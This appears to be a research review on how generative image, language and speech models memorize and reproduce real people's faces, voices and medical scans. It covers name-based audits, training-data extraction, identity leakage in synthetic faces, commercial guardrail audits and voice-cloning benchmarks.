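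To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. For the model trained on fixed texts, the classifier predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy until just before the text stated it. That model had tied the employer to everything that came earlier, including the birthday and university. For the model trained on texts with varied wording and order, the classifier could predict nearly all six facts before the biography stated any of them. Because no other fact reliably came before the employer in those texts, the model had to attach the employer to the name.

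*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same dataset and also treats variation in the text as crucial for knowledge that goes beyond memorization. But variation is not always necessary or sufficient for flexible recall. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the original training data, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one fixed biography. And when Wei and colleagues planted reworded versions of multiple-choice exam questions, their models did no better than chance on the originals.

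For images, the caption experiments support the claim about repetition, since copying was greatest when picture and caption were repeated together. There is less evidence that varied pictures produce a flexible likeness. In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Jeong and Lee (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures of a castle, a mountain site and an arena. They held the number of pictures at 120 and changed only how alike they were, from near-identical views to varied ones. They then prompted the model for each landmark together with another object. The more alike the training pictures were, the more the landmark tended to crowd out the other object.

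Another AI model judged the results by answering five yes-or-no questions about the landmark and five about the other object. With *a* and *b* as the numbers of yes answers, the score is

dominance = 100 · a · (5 − b) / 25

An unmistakable castle (*a* = 5) beside an almost complete second object (*b* = 4) scores 20, as does a faint trace of a castle (*a* = 1) with no second object. A low score can therefore mean either that the landmark combines well with other things or that the model barely learned it. Only the first would support a flexible likeness.

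The nearest test with people is in *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026), which trains a separate "memory", a list of numbers, for each of 30 people. It then checks whether a new picture of someone, with a different pose, expression or scene, matches that person's memory better than the other 29. After 25 training steps, 77% of the 300 new pictures did, but after 5,000 steps only 12% did, against 3% by chance. Longer training on the same material seems to have replaced a general likeness with details that don't carry over to new pictures. However, by then one person's memory was the best match for 199 of the 300 pictures, so part of the drop may only be because scores from different memories were no longer comparable. The experiment also tests recognition and doesn't vary the number of photos.

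### Whether well-covered people help the others

Variety in the material about some people can also improve a model's recall of others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to a training set in which the original people still had one each. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more realistic biographies written by another language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

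The celebrity biographies contained no information about the other people. The model seems to have learned a way of storing facts from the celebrities' texts, because with them present, it also tied the poorly covered people's facts more directly to their names. The added texts had to be similar in form to the originals. When Allen-Zhu and Li used general books and encyclopedia articles instead, the model still struggled.

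An image model might likewise learn to attach a face to a name from thousands of well-photographed celebrities, and then need fewer pictures of Beth. If so, the number of pictures needed to learn an obscure person would depend partly on how many famous people are in the training data. But Allen-Zhu and Li's basic models were trained on each biography at least 540 times, so even their poorly covered people had far more exposure than a private citizen with a few photos online.

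### The missing experiment with faces

No published experiment seems to have planted pictures of a person's face in training data and varied how many there were. Bonnaire et al. and Aparicio Rodriguez et al. ran controlled experiments on faces, but neither team varied the number of pictures per person.

The existing results don't transfer easily to faces. Both sets of biographies test facts, and a model can learn someone's birthday without learning their manner. Wei and colleagues came closest to testing manner when they planted chats by users with assigned personalities. The models memorized the chats but did little better than chance at picking a user's personality from ten descriptions.

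The image experiments by Somepalli and by Jeong and Lee used fine-tuning, which adds all the chosen pictures at the end of training. In Hubble, the model best memorized texts that appeared late in training, so fine-tuning may exaggerate how easily a large model memorizes something from its original data. Hubble is also limited in scale, since its largest corpus is about a thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3.

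Some pictures of real people also fall between exact copies and different photos. Online shops, for example, reuse one photo of a model with a new design on each shirt. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026) found in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* that the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" alone made an older Stable Diffusion model return a real person's face.

A direct test would use several hundred invented faces, each with a name, and randomly assign each one 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 training pictures. Half of the people would get copies of a single picture, and the other half would get different pictures. Researchers would then prompt the trained model with each name and compare the results with pictures of that person kept out of training. A small version is feasible, since Kriplani and colleagues trained their model on 200,000 images in under five days with four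 processors.

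## Audits and extraction from finished models

Outsiders rarely control a model's training data, and often they can't see it. As *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) notes, many developers of models that combine images and text don't disclose what they trained on, so people can't check whether the data includes their pictures. An auditor can still prompt the finished model and study its outputs to learn whether it reproduces someone, and sometimes whether it trained on a particular picture. The auditor learns less about why the model reproduces that person, because they have to rely on stand-ins for the training data, such as the person's fame.

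### Testing a name without a photo

The NAMESAKES dataset, which includes "Jolie Fuster", has 1,269 pairs of real and altered names and covers a wide range of fame. Alper and colleagues started with about 190,000 English Wikipedia entries on people and measured fame by page views on January 1, 2026. Because most entries get little traffic, they sampled evenly across the logarithm of page views, from Shakira (about 100,000 views) to the businessman Remo Ruffini (about 10). They altered each name by replacing each part with a similarly spelled one that began with the same letter, so Diana Ross became Dyana Rossi. None of the altered names belonged to anyone on the original list.

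They then had four freely downloadable models make four pictures for each name: the base version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Flux.1-dev, and a faster version of each, SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1-schnell. From the pictures they calculated two signals. Dispersion measures how much the faces made for one name vary:

dispersion = (1/4) · Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

where eᵢ is the embedding of one picture and ē is the average of the four. Because the embeddings all have length 1, this equals 0.75 × (1 − the average cosine similarity between the pictures). Four identical faces would score 0. Altered names averaged 0.58 in SDXL base, which means that two pictures made for the same name had a similarity of only about 0.23. If the model has learned a face, the four pictures should agree more closely.

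Centroid similarity compares the average embedding for one name with the averages for all the other names and reports the highest similarity. A high score points to fabrication, because two unfamiliar names that suggest the same sex, age and ethnicity should produce much the same generic face, while a learned face should belong to only one name.

Neither signal requires a photo of the person being tested, but Alper and colleagues used photos of other people to estimate how much weight to give each signal in each model. They then predicted likeness for names they had held back, and separately trained a classifier to distinguish real names from altered ones. In the table, a separation of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

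| Model | Share of variation in likeness predicted | Separation, more famous half | Separation, less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL base | 58% | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 44% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux.1-dev | 35% | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux.1-schnell | 33% | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Dispersion alone predicted 55% of the variation in SDXL base but only 14% in Flux.1-schnell, probably because the faster models, and Flux models generally, produce less varied pictures. Such a model may draw even an invented face consistently, which would make consistency weak evidence that the face is real.

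For the least famous tenth of the names, separation was between 0.41 and 0.56, close to chance in every model. This suggests that the classifier's results for more famous people did not come from detecting odd-looking altered names (such as "Davud Mickley Evins"), since that should have worked for obscure people too. It also suggests that having a Wikipedia page with a photo is not enough for a model to learn someone's face.

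### How much fame explains

The correlation between fame and likeness to the real person ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model. Fame therefore accounts for 13% to 28% of the variation in likeness (the square of the correlation), leaving most of it unexplained.

Part of the gap must come from using one day's page views to measure fame. A single day's views are a noisy measure, and that day came after the developers had trained all four models. Page views also don't measure how often a person appears in the training images, so the link with that frequency could be stronger. Duplication, consistency or distinctiveness could explain some of the rest, but Alper and colleagues didn't measure them.

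The likeness score is another source of error. To check it, the team had online workers rate how closely SDXL base's pictures of 100 celebrities resembled the real people. Besides the gap between White and Asian celebrities, agreement between the score and the ratings was lower for Black celebrities (0.44) than for Hispanic or Latino ones (0.72), and lower for women (0.47) than for men (0.65). The figures for single groups are rough because the sample had only 100 celebrities, but they suggest that a low score for an Asian actress doesn't prove the model can't reproduce her likeness.

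In SDXL base, the two signals predicted likeness scores worst for Black people (39% of the variation, against 60% for White people), yet the classifier separated real names from altered ones best for the same group (0.96). Alper and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have settled the question, that errors in the face embeddings could lower the first figure without lowering the second, and that the altered names might be associated with a different ethnicity from the originals.

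They also advise against relying on the test alone for any one person. The precision and recall they report for SDXL base imply that the classifier mistook about 15% of the altered names for real ones. Screening a thousand private citizens could therefore produce roughly 150 false alarms even if the model had learned none of their likenesses.

### Asking whether a person's photos were in the data

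An auditor who does have photos can use them to test a model that recognizes images. CLIP, released by OpenAI, places pictures and captions in a shared embedding space so that a picture lies close to its caption. Several image generators, including Stable Diffusion, have used it to process prompts. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP models up to 30 photos of an actor and 1,000 possible names, using 21 phrasings such as "a photo of" followed by the name. They inferred that the actor was in the training data if the model picked the correct name for most of the photos with at least one phrasing, which would almost never happen by guessing.

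The team added captioned photos of 100 actors to a collection of 2.8 million images, varying the number from 1 to 75 per actor, and trained new models on it. These models were recognizers, and a similar planting experiment seems to be missing for image generators. One kind of model identified 25% of the actors with a single photo of each, about two-thirds with 10 photos, and more than 95% with 75. For 100 other actors left out of the data, the test gave a false alarm less than 2% of the time.

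The researchers also tested models that others had trained on 400 million images. The largest model identified about three in five of the people who had 25 to 50 images each in the collection. This collection was about 140 times larger than the earlier one, but similar success required only a few times as many photos per person. The number of photos needed doesn't seem to be either a fixed count or a fixed share of the collection, although the two models also differed in size. The test produced no false alarms on the larger collection, but the researchers had found only eight people absent from it, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31%.

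These figures do not apply directly to generation, because choosing a name from a list is much easier than drawing the face. Similarly, Wei and colleagues' language models could often pick out a planted fact that they couldn't produce from a name. One photo may be enough for a model to recognize someone, but reproducing them may take far more.

Other tests check whether a particular picture was in the training data. Bohacek and Farid (*GenAI Confessions*, 2025) gave generators a picture and its caption and asked for new versions, letting the model depart further from the original each time. Pictures from the training data came back less changed than unfamiliar ones. The test was about 85% accurate on a copy of Stable Diffusion that the researchers had fine-tuned on 100 street photos. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 74% of the training pictures.

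The method also worked on 74 pictures that Stable Diffusion was already known to copy, and on 10 that Midjourney, a commercial generator, was known to copy. These are favorable cases, since a picture from recent fine-tuning or one the model is known to copy should be unusually easy to detect. The comparison pictures for the last two sets were also AI-generated, so the method could have been partly detecting the difference between real and artificial pictures. The study doesn't show that someone could use the method to find an ordinary holiday photo among billions of training images.

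### Extracting pictures, and the test of unusual ones

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" (Carlini et al., 2023) provided early evidence that large image generators copy their training data. The researchers took captions from heavily duplicated training images, generated many pictures from each, and looked for captions that kept producing almost the same picture. From the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, they recovered 94 that met their strict pixel rule and 13 more that looked like copies to the eye. (The paper gives the total as 109, though the two figures add up to 107.) A recognizable person was the main subject of 58% of the recovered images.

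Most of the recovered images had at least 100 copies in the training set. Because the search covered only duplicated images, it can't measure how rarely a model copies a picture that appears once. The later planting experiments are better evidence on duplication. The 2023 study shows, however, that the effect occurs in a large model that the public was already using, and that portraits are among the pictures affected.

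This study remains the main direct evidence on whether large generators reproduce unusual images. Nasr and colleagues scored each training image by its average distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbors in CLIP's embedding space. Images with many near-copies score low, so the highest-scoring images have few or none. Google's Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images, each of which appeared only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 most unusual images in its training data.

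The Imagen result shows that a large model can copy a picture that appeared only once in its training data. It does not show that the picture was copied because it was unusual, since the team ran no matching test on 500 ordinary pictures that also appeared once. The failure with Stable Diffusion is less informative than it looks, because finding none in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, roughly the rate at which the team recovered duplicated images. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to Imagen's greater size, longer training and smaller dataset. Outsiders can't check this, because Google didn't release the training data.

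The team also trained 16 smaller models on random halves of a standard collection of small photos and tested how easily they could tell whether each photo had been in a model's half. The easiest photos to detect were all visually strange, and the hardest were all duplicates. An item-by-item measure should produce this pattern, since removing one of two identical pictures changes little. The result supports the idea that unusual pictures leave a stronger individual trace, even when the model doesn't output them.

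Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, soon confirmed the copying with a method that needed far less computation, and extended it to newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Some of the copies were what Webster calls template verbatims, which reproduce most of a training picture but change part of it. These still appeared in systems whose developers had removed duplicates, and a simple comparison of whole images can miss them. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on unusual images in a large text-to-image model. That test also scored how unusual the whole picture was, so a plain headshot of a person with very distinctive features could score as ordinary, while a blurred photo of an average-looking person could rank among the most unusual.

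### Faces without names

Some generators produce people without using anyone's name. Developers of face-recognition systems, for example, use them to create large sets of artificial faces, partly to avoid collecting photos of real people. That purpose fails if the artificial faces closely match real people in the generator's training data, which researchers call identity leakage.

The usual check for leakage finds the real face most similar to each artificial one and counts a leak if the similarity passes a recognition threshold. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to nine sets of artificial faces. At a threshold that only 0.1% of pairs of different people should pass, the check flagged practically every artificial face as a leak from CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,000 photos. It did so even for sets whose developers had not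 used CASIA-WebFace at any stage, which the researchers call phantom leakage.

Chance explains much of it. If an unrelated face has a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold, comparing it with 494,000 photos should produce about 494 matches by chance, so almost everyone has a lookalike in a collection that large. The result also depends heavily on the recognition model. For the same artificial faces and celebrity photos, the share of supposed leaks was 0.3% with one recognizer and 97.4% with another.

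A sounder test asks whether artificial people are closer to real people than real people are to each other. Borsukiewicz and colleagues average the scores of five recognizers and calculate what they call scaled overlap:

scaled overlap = 100 · ∫ f(x) · F(x) dx

For each artificial person, x is the similarity to the closest real person, and f is the distribution of x. F(x) is the share of real people whose similarity to the closest other real person is below x. A result of 50 means artificial people are no closer to real people than real people are to one another, and a higher result suggests leakage.

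Three of the nine sets scored above 50 when the researchers averaged all the pictures of each artificial person: CemiFace at 93.3, SFace2 at 68.5 and IDNet at 57.1. In CemiFace, 5 of the 55 pictures of each artificial person were copies of a real photo. Without those five, the score was still about 89. For single pictures it was about 49, no higher than chance resemblance would explain, so the leak became clear only when the researchers averaged each person's pictures.

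CemiFace scored 93.3 when compared with the collection linked to the recognition model that had supplied the identities, but only 44.4 when compared with the photos that trained its generator. The likenesses therefore came mainly from facial information that the developers fed into the generator, which is closer to reproduction from a sample than to memorization of the generator's training data.

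Individuals can leak even when a set scores below 50, because scaled overlap is an average. Suppose a set scores 15 and its developers replace 1% of the artificial people with exact copies of real ones, each scoring 100. The total rises only to 15.85, which would still look reassuring even though the copied people would have good reason to complain.

### Patient scans

Generative models can also reproduce medical images of people who have never been in the public eye. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained diffusion models on knee, brain and heart scans and on X-rays, without text prompts. They then generated as many images as each training set contained. On average, the models reproduced 37.2% of the training scans in some form, and 68.7% of the generated images were copies.

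Dar and colleagues compared the training scans with unseen scans that weren't used in training, a kind of comparison group that the usual test of artificial faces lacks. They set the threshold for a copy so that only 5% of the training scans had an unseen scan that close. For X-rays, with 10,000 generated and 10,000 unseen images, 32.6% of the training scans had a generated image that close. Chance resemblance can't account for this difference. A person who checked samples by eye mostly agreed with the automatic labels.

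Removing names from scans does little to protect patients. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that matched brain scans to individual patients with 100% accuracy from the shape of the brain. Someone who already had one scan of a patient could, in principle, recognize a copy of another scan of that patient.

The high rates are probably due more to the small training sets than to anything particular to medical images. The heart model had only 242 training scans and the knee model 904, and Dar and colleagues found that larger sets reduced copying while longer training increased it. These findings are consistent with the delay before copying that Bonnaire and colleagues measured. A private citizen's portrait among billions of web images is therefore probably much less likely to be copied than a patient's scan in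 a set of 242.

Medical models also offer hints about distinctiveness. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* reports that artificial tumors resembled training examples more closely than artificial healthy anatomy did. The researchers suggest that tumors are more prone to memorization because their shapes and positions are more unusual, though they judged that their model had not memorized its data overall. Scardace and colleagues cite a finding that models memorize small classes of images more readily than large ones. Both results fit the theory about rare examples, but small classes are rare as well as unusual, and neither study deals with faces.

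### Refusal and inability

Audits of commercial systems are also harder to interpret, because a system that doesn't show a person may never have learned the face, or the developer's safeguards may be blocking it. A filter can reject a prompt that contains a certain name, or check the finished picture and withhold it. Software can also rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model. If it replaces an actress's name with "a blonde woman in her thirties", the user gets varied, generic faces, which NAMESAKES treats as a sign that the model doesn't know the name.

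Developers can also remove names from captions before training. Conceptual Captions, the collection that Hintersdorf and colleagues used for their smaller models, replaces people's names with words such as "actor". A model trained on such captions might learn what someone looks like without connecting the face to a name. It would then be unable to reproduce the person from a name, but a user could still supply a photo.

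Something like this may have happened with Flux. Its downloadable versions run on a user's own computer without a filter, yet they draw celebrities less faithfully than SDXL does. Alper and colleagues mention online speculation that the developers rewrote captions or removed names, which nobody outside the company can confirm. It seems unlikely that they removed every famous name, because the test separated the more famous half of the names from their altered versions quite well in Flux.1-dev (0.89). The model evidently responds to many real names, even when the face is a poor likeness.

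In March 2026, a team led by Sony AI tested three downloadable image models and eleven commercial ones. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, used 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and logos. Some prompts gave the name, and others only described the appearance. Another AI model then judged whether each picture contained a recognizable person, character or logo. Pictures from all 14 models show how the outcomes differed for three examples:

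| Subject | Refused | Recognizable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's logo | 4 | 34 | 18 |
| Wonder Woman | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Daniel Craig | 7 | 19 | 30 |

Craig's case fits a wider pattern. Across the test, celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate of the five categories and by far the lowest rate of recognizable pictures. Visible refusals therefore can't be the main reason so few celebrities were recognizable.

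Hoag and colleagues can't determine the reason. Developers might have removed celebrities from the training data, made the model unlearn them, or altered the faces after generation. Many of the descriptions were also too vague to identify anyone. One described Craig as a tall, lean actor with short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jawline, which fits many men. The judge was only moderately reliable and may have been worse at naming real faces than costumed characters.

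Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused nearly every prompt containing a name, except those asking for logos. Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1% of all prompts, and the three downloadable models refused none. A celebrity missing from Amazon's output may therefore still be present in its models' weights. Bohacek and Farid encountered a similar difference when they needed artificial pictures of celebrities for comparison. OpenAI's DALL-E refused to make many of them, so they used Stable Diffusion 3.

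Google's Nano Banana returned errors for 39% of the short descriptions of celebrities and 34% of the long ones, although none of these prompts contained a name. A list of banned names could not have caused these errors, so the system may check the description or the finished picture. The evidence is indirect because Nano Banana gives no reason when it rejects a prompt, and Hoag and colleagues had to count "unknown" errors as refusals.

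In their audit, recognizable results were also 1.7 times as common for more popular subjects as for less popular ones, while refusals were only 1.2 times as common. This agrees with the link between fame and likeness in NAMESAKES. But the researchers acknowledge that the judge was probably also better at recognizing popular subjects, so the true difference may be smaller. The results cover systems as they were in March 2026, not newer ones such as GPT-Image-2.

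No comparable audit of commercial video generators seems to be available, and the generators' rules about likenesses could easily distort the results of one. According to a news report cited in *Dream machine* (2026), OpenAI's Sora 2 launched with protections for celebrities who had not agreed to the use of their likeness, but these did not cover dead celebrities. An audit that prompted Sora 2 with actors' names might therefore find that it reproduces dead actors better than living ones, even if it had trained on far more footage of the living.

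## Cloning a face or voice from a supplied sample

The audits above tested what a model produces from a name or description. When a user supplies a photo or recording instead, how often that person appears in the training data matters much less than whether the data contains enough people like them.

### How a model copies a stranger

Older speech systems could produce only the voices in their training data, as *Eigenvoice Synthesis based on Model Editing for Speaker Generation* (2025) explains. Newer ones add an encoder, a network that turns a recording of any length into a fixed-size embedding. A generator then receives the embedding and the text to speak.

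Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confucius4-TTS*, describe how such an encoder learns to capture the voice and ignore the words. They trained their system on about 500,000 hours of speech in 14 languages, sorted by speaker. Each training example uses two different recordings of one person. The encoder turns the first into an embedding *e*. From *e* and the text of the second recording, the generator has to predict the second recording's speech tokens, y₁, y₂ and so on. Training reduces

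loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | text, e, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the generator gives to the correct next token. The words in the first recording are of little use for predicting the second. The speaker's pitch, timbre and rhythm are useful, so the encoder learns to keep them. It may also keep the hiss of a microphone if both recordings share it.

A trained model can map a clip of a speaker who wasn't in the training data to a new point in the embedding space. The generator then produces a voice for that point using what it learned from similar speakers. The copy should be less accurate if the training data included few similar speakers.

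Some developers take their encoder from a speaker-recognition model and leave it unchanged. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes a system whose encoder is trained together with the generator, on all 32 languages in the training data. The developers report that this improved clarity and similarity to the sampled voice. An encoder taken from another model may not have been trained on some of those languages.

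Image generators can copy a face in much the same way, using a photo and a face embedding. Testing them on people who weren't in the training data takes some care. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), which presents a method for transferring a face from a few photos, compares its 240 test faces with its training data. Seventy had a similarity of at least 0.5 to someone in that data. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 added only five more, which suggests that most of the 70 were people in the training data rather than lookalikes.

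Deleting training data doesn't prevent a model from cloning a voice from a supplied sample, so *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) tries to make a speech model unable to copy chosen speakers.

### Clones scored beside real recordings

Two recordings of the same person never match perfectly, so a clone's similarity score means little without a score for real speech to compare it with. Seed-TTS-eval, a common test of voice cloning, has about 1,000 English and 2,000 Chinese samples, each with a reference clip and another real recording of the same speaker. *MiniMax-Speech* reports the score for those real recordings, and Wang and colleagues report scores for newer systems using the same test and scoring model.

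| Compared with the reference clip | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Another real recording of the speaker | 0.730 | 0.750 |
| Seed-TTS (2024) | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| MiniMax-Speech (2025), clip only | 0.692 | 0.783 |
| MiniMax-Speech (2025), clip and transcript | 0.738 | 0.799 |
| Confucius4-TTS (2026), clip only | 0.700 | 0.765 |
| Confucius4-TTS (2026), clip and transcript | 0.715 | 0.766 |
| X-Voice (2026) | 0.627 | 0.746 |
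| Qwen3-TTS (2026) | 0.714 | 0.770 |
| OmniVoice (2026) | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| VoxCPM2 (2026) | 0.752 | 0.793 |

Most of these clones score higher than the real recordings in Chinese, and several do in English. As with ZONOS3-Mini, such a score means the clone is close to one particular clip. Adding the clip's transcript makes the delivery follow the clip more closely, and it raised MiniMax-Speech's English score by 0.046. It also made the speech slightly less clear, and listeners found the version made from the clip alone more natural.

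Seed-TTS had the highest English score in 2024 and still does. This test is therefore now of little use for measuring progress in likeness, and the newer systems may differ mainly in other ways, such as the number of languages they cover.

Listeners can also rank systems differently from the scoring model. Wang and colleagues asked speakers of English, Chinese, Korean and Japanese to rank six systems on how well each kept a speaker's timbre in a new language. Confucius4-TTS came first in all four language pairs, ahead of OmniVoice and VoxCPM2, which both beat it in the table. The developers ran this comparison on their own recordings and across languages, so it doesn't prove the scoring model wrong.

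Scores from different scoring models are not comparable. *Monotonicity-Guided Semantic Alignment for Zero-shot Multispeaker Image-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports 0.935 for clones of speakers who were not in its training data. That is far higher than any score in the table, but the paper's scoring model gives recordings of two different people an average of 0.658.

### Voices that are rare in the training data

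An average over a thousand samples can hide a group of people whom a system copies badly, such as speakers of a particular language. In a test reported by Wang and colleagues, with two speakers per language, an older ElevenLabs model scored 0.738 for Japanese but 0.369 for Vietnamese. It also got about 73% of the Vietnamese words wrong, so it had presumably learned little of the language. Newer systems scored between 0.69 and 0.79 for Vietnamese. Two speakers are too few to represent a language, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

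Even in a well-covered language, recordings of some groups of speakers are rare. *VoiceTTA* (2026) identifies accented, children's and slurred speech as underrepresented in existing collections, and proposes adapting the model to each such clip at the time of use.

In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) used six systems to clone the voices of 14 gender-expansive speakers (people who do not identify as cisgender) and 14 others, using about 10 seconds of speech from each person. Sixteen listeners rated how similar the clones were to the originals, from 0 to 100.

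| System | Gender-expansive voices | Other voices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5TTS | 74.7 | 67.8 | +6.9 |
| E2TTS | 72.1 | 65.2 | +6.9 |
| CosyVoice2 | 62.6 | 56.1 | +6.5 |
| Zonos | 46.8 | 50.1 | −3.3 |
| XTTS | 42.9 | 55.0 | −12.2 |
| LinaSpeech | 39.9 | 58.9 | −19.0 |

Three systems copied the gender-expansive voices better and two copied them worse. The difference for Zonos was not statistically significant.

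Listeners heard only four of the 14 speakers in each group. The published statistics match a test that treats all 192 ratings per group and system as independent, even though they concern the same four voices. If a system handles one or two of those voices badly, that could account for much of a difference between the groups. The two groups also came from separate collections, so recording conditions may have affected the ratings. But every system copied the same eight speakers, so the difference can't have changed direction between systems simply because one group is harder to copy.

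Francis and colleagues suggest that the training data explains the pattern. F5TTS and E2TTS were trained on spontaneous speech gathered "in the wild", while XTTS and LinaSpeech were trained on recordings of people reading aloud. Spontaneous speech probably includes a wider range of speakers, which would fit the idea that coverage of the population matters. However, the comparison covers only four systems, and they differ in many other ways.

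The automatic scores did not always match listeners' ratings. Listeners rated XTTS about 12 points worse on gender-expansive voices, but two of the three speaker-recognition models showed no significant difference and the third gave those voices slightly higher scores. For Zonos, one model gave higher scores to the gender-expansive group, one gave higher scores to the other group and one showed no difference. All three were consistent with listeners' ratings for LinaSpeech, where the gap was largest. A developer who relied on one scoring model could easily miss that their system works badly for one group.

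Evidence is mixed on how well voice cloning preserves accents. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* suggests that voice generators tend to make accents and speaking styles more alike, closer to a preferred norm. But PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* describes a study in which listeners judged clones to have slightly stronger regional accents than the originals. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared British and American voices and found no systematic difference in how real the clones sounded relative to recordings. Both accents are common in English speech data, so this is only weak evidence about rarer ones, and the study included only two Indian speakers.

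### Disordered speech

In *Exploring Dysphonic Artificial Intelligence Voice Cloning for Speech Intelligibility in Noise*, Bottalico, Nudelman and colleagues (2026) used a commercial system to clone twelve people's voices from about a minute of speech each. Six of the people had healthy voices and six had dysphonia, which makes a voice rough, strained or breathy. In background noise, intelligibility for the men with dysphonia was 35.5% in real recordings and 66.5% in clones. In their summary for the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026), the team reports that listeners also found the dysphonic clones easier to identify as AI than the healthy ones. The team concludes that the system had unintentionally cleaned up the disorder.

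The same page describes other research showing that clones are generally easier to understand in noise than the people they copy, so part of the gain for dysphonic speakers may be unrelated to their disorder. *Evaluating AI-Generated Speech for Intelligibility Analysis in Dysphonic and Non-Dysphonic Speakers*, an abstract by Bottalico, Nudelman and colleagues, largely the same team, concluded the opposite, that synthetic speech can keep breathiness and hoarseness. The later study had only six dysphonic speakers, so the question remains open.

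There is better evidence that clones can keep some features of dysarthria, a group of speech disorders with neurological causes such as cerebral palsy. In *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) cloned eight speakers' voices from one sentence each, about seven seconds long. They then fine-tuned a speech recognizer on the clones and tested it on real recordings of the same people. Its word error rate fell from 31.6% to 26.0%, close to the 24.4% it reached after training on real dysarthric speech. Training on the clones should have helped little if cloning had removed everything unusual about the speech.

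Training on the clones also reduced errors on other people's speech. For speakers with cerebral palsy in a separate collection, the error rate fell from 54.7% to 41.6%, compared with 48.9% after training on real recordings. Singh and colleagues didn't run the same test with clones of typical speakers, so some of the gain may come from the extra variety of sentences.

Likeness varied widely among the eight speakers. For four of them, the clones formed tight groups in the embedding space, close to the original clip. A fifth speaker's clones were spread out near other people's, and some of a sixth speaker's were farther from the original. The severity of dysarthria doesn't explain this well, because one of the tight groups came from a speaker with a moderate-to-severe form, while the most scattered clones came from a speaker with a moderate form.

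The consistency of a person's voice may affect how well a clone represents it. Dysarthric speech can change with fatigue or as a disease progresses, and a seven-second clip records only one moment. The clone may therefore resemble the clip but be a poor likeness of how the person usually sounds.

### Faces

Changing the training data is the most direct way to test how population coverage affects face cloning. *SynthFaces* (2026) presents a large set of artificial people balanced across demographic groups, and uses data from the project to fine-tune IP-Adapter-FaceID, an add-on that lets an image generator copy a face from a photo. Average face similarity rose significantly on a benchmark designed to cover many groups, while results for people in fuller scenes stayed about the same. This supports the idea that training on a better mix of other people improves copies of someone the model has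 never trained on.

Some of the improvement may come from face size rather than balance, because the new data could also have changed how large the model draws faces. *SynthFaces* warns that a model can learn face size from its training pictures, and smaller faces get lower similarity scores.

*FLUID* (2025) shows what can happen when a generator's training set is narrow. It describes a method that disguises people in photos by giving them different faces, using a generator trained on celebrity portraits. Infants sometimes came out with adult features or severe distortions. Some faces from ethnic minorities shifted toward stereotypically White features, and glasses and jewelry lost detail. The method changes identities on purpose, so these failures don't measure likeness, but a generator with the same gaps would copy an infant's face poorly.

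Photo editing has a similar problem. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) proposes adding a written description of the person's visible features to the editing prompt, such as "deep brown skin with warm undertones". The description avoids labels such as "Black" because they might trigger stereotypes the model learned in training.

Likeness also declines as a user keeps editing. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tested four successive edits to celebrity photos, including changes to hair, accessories and pose. Similarity to the original fell at every step in every model, and it fell most at the first edit, when a generated image replaced the real photo.

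Average similarity can also hide how often a system succeeds. Suppose one system always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half. Both average 0.6, but at a matching threshold of 0.7 the first never succeeds and the second succeeds half the time. Ren and colleagues therefore also report the share of pictures that pass at each threshold. This share is more useful for predicting impersonation, because someone who can make ten pictures needs only one that passes.

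### How much extra photos help

Benchmarks give little direct evidence on how much the number of photos matters. The preference for Phota's multi-photo profiles isn't conclusive, because the competing systems also differed in other ways.

A simple calculation shows what to expect. Suppose that any two photos of a person have a similarity of *c*, which measures the person's consistency, and that the system averages the embeddings of *n* photos. The similarity between that average and a new photo of the person is then

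c · √n / √(1 + (n − 1) · c)

With c = 0.6, one photo gives 0.60, four give 0.72, and the limit for any number of photos is about 0.77. With c = 0.4, the figures are 0.40, 0.54 and 0.63. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few photos, and people whose appearance varies more gain proportionally more from extra photos.

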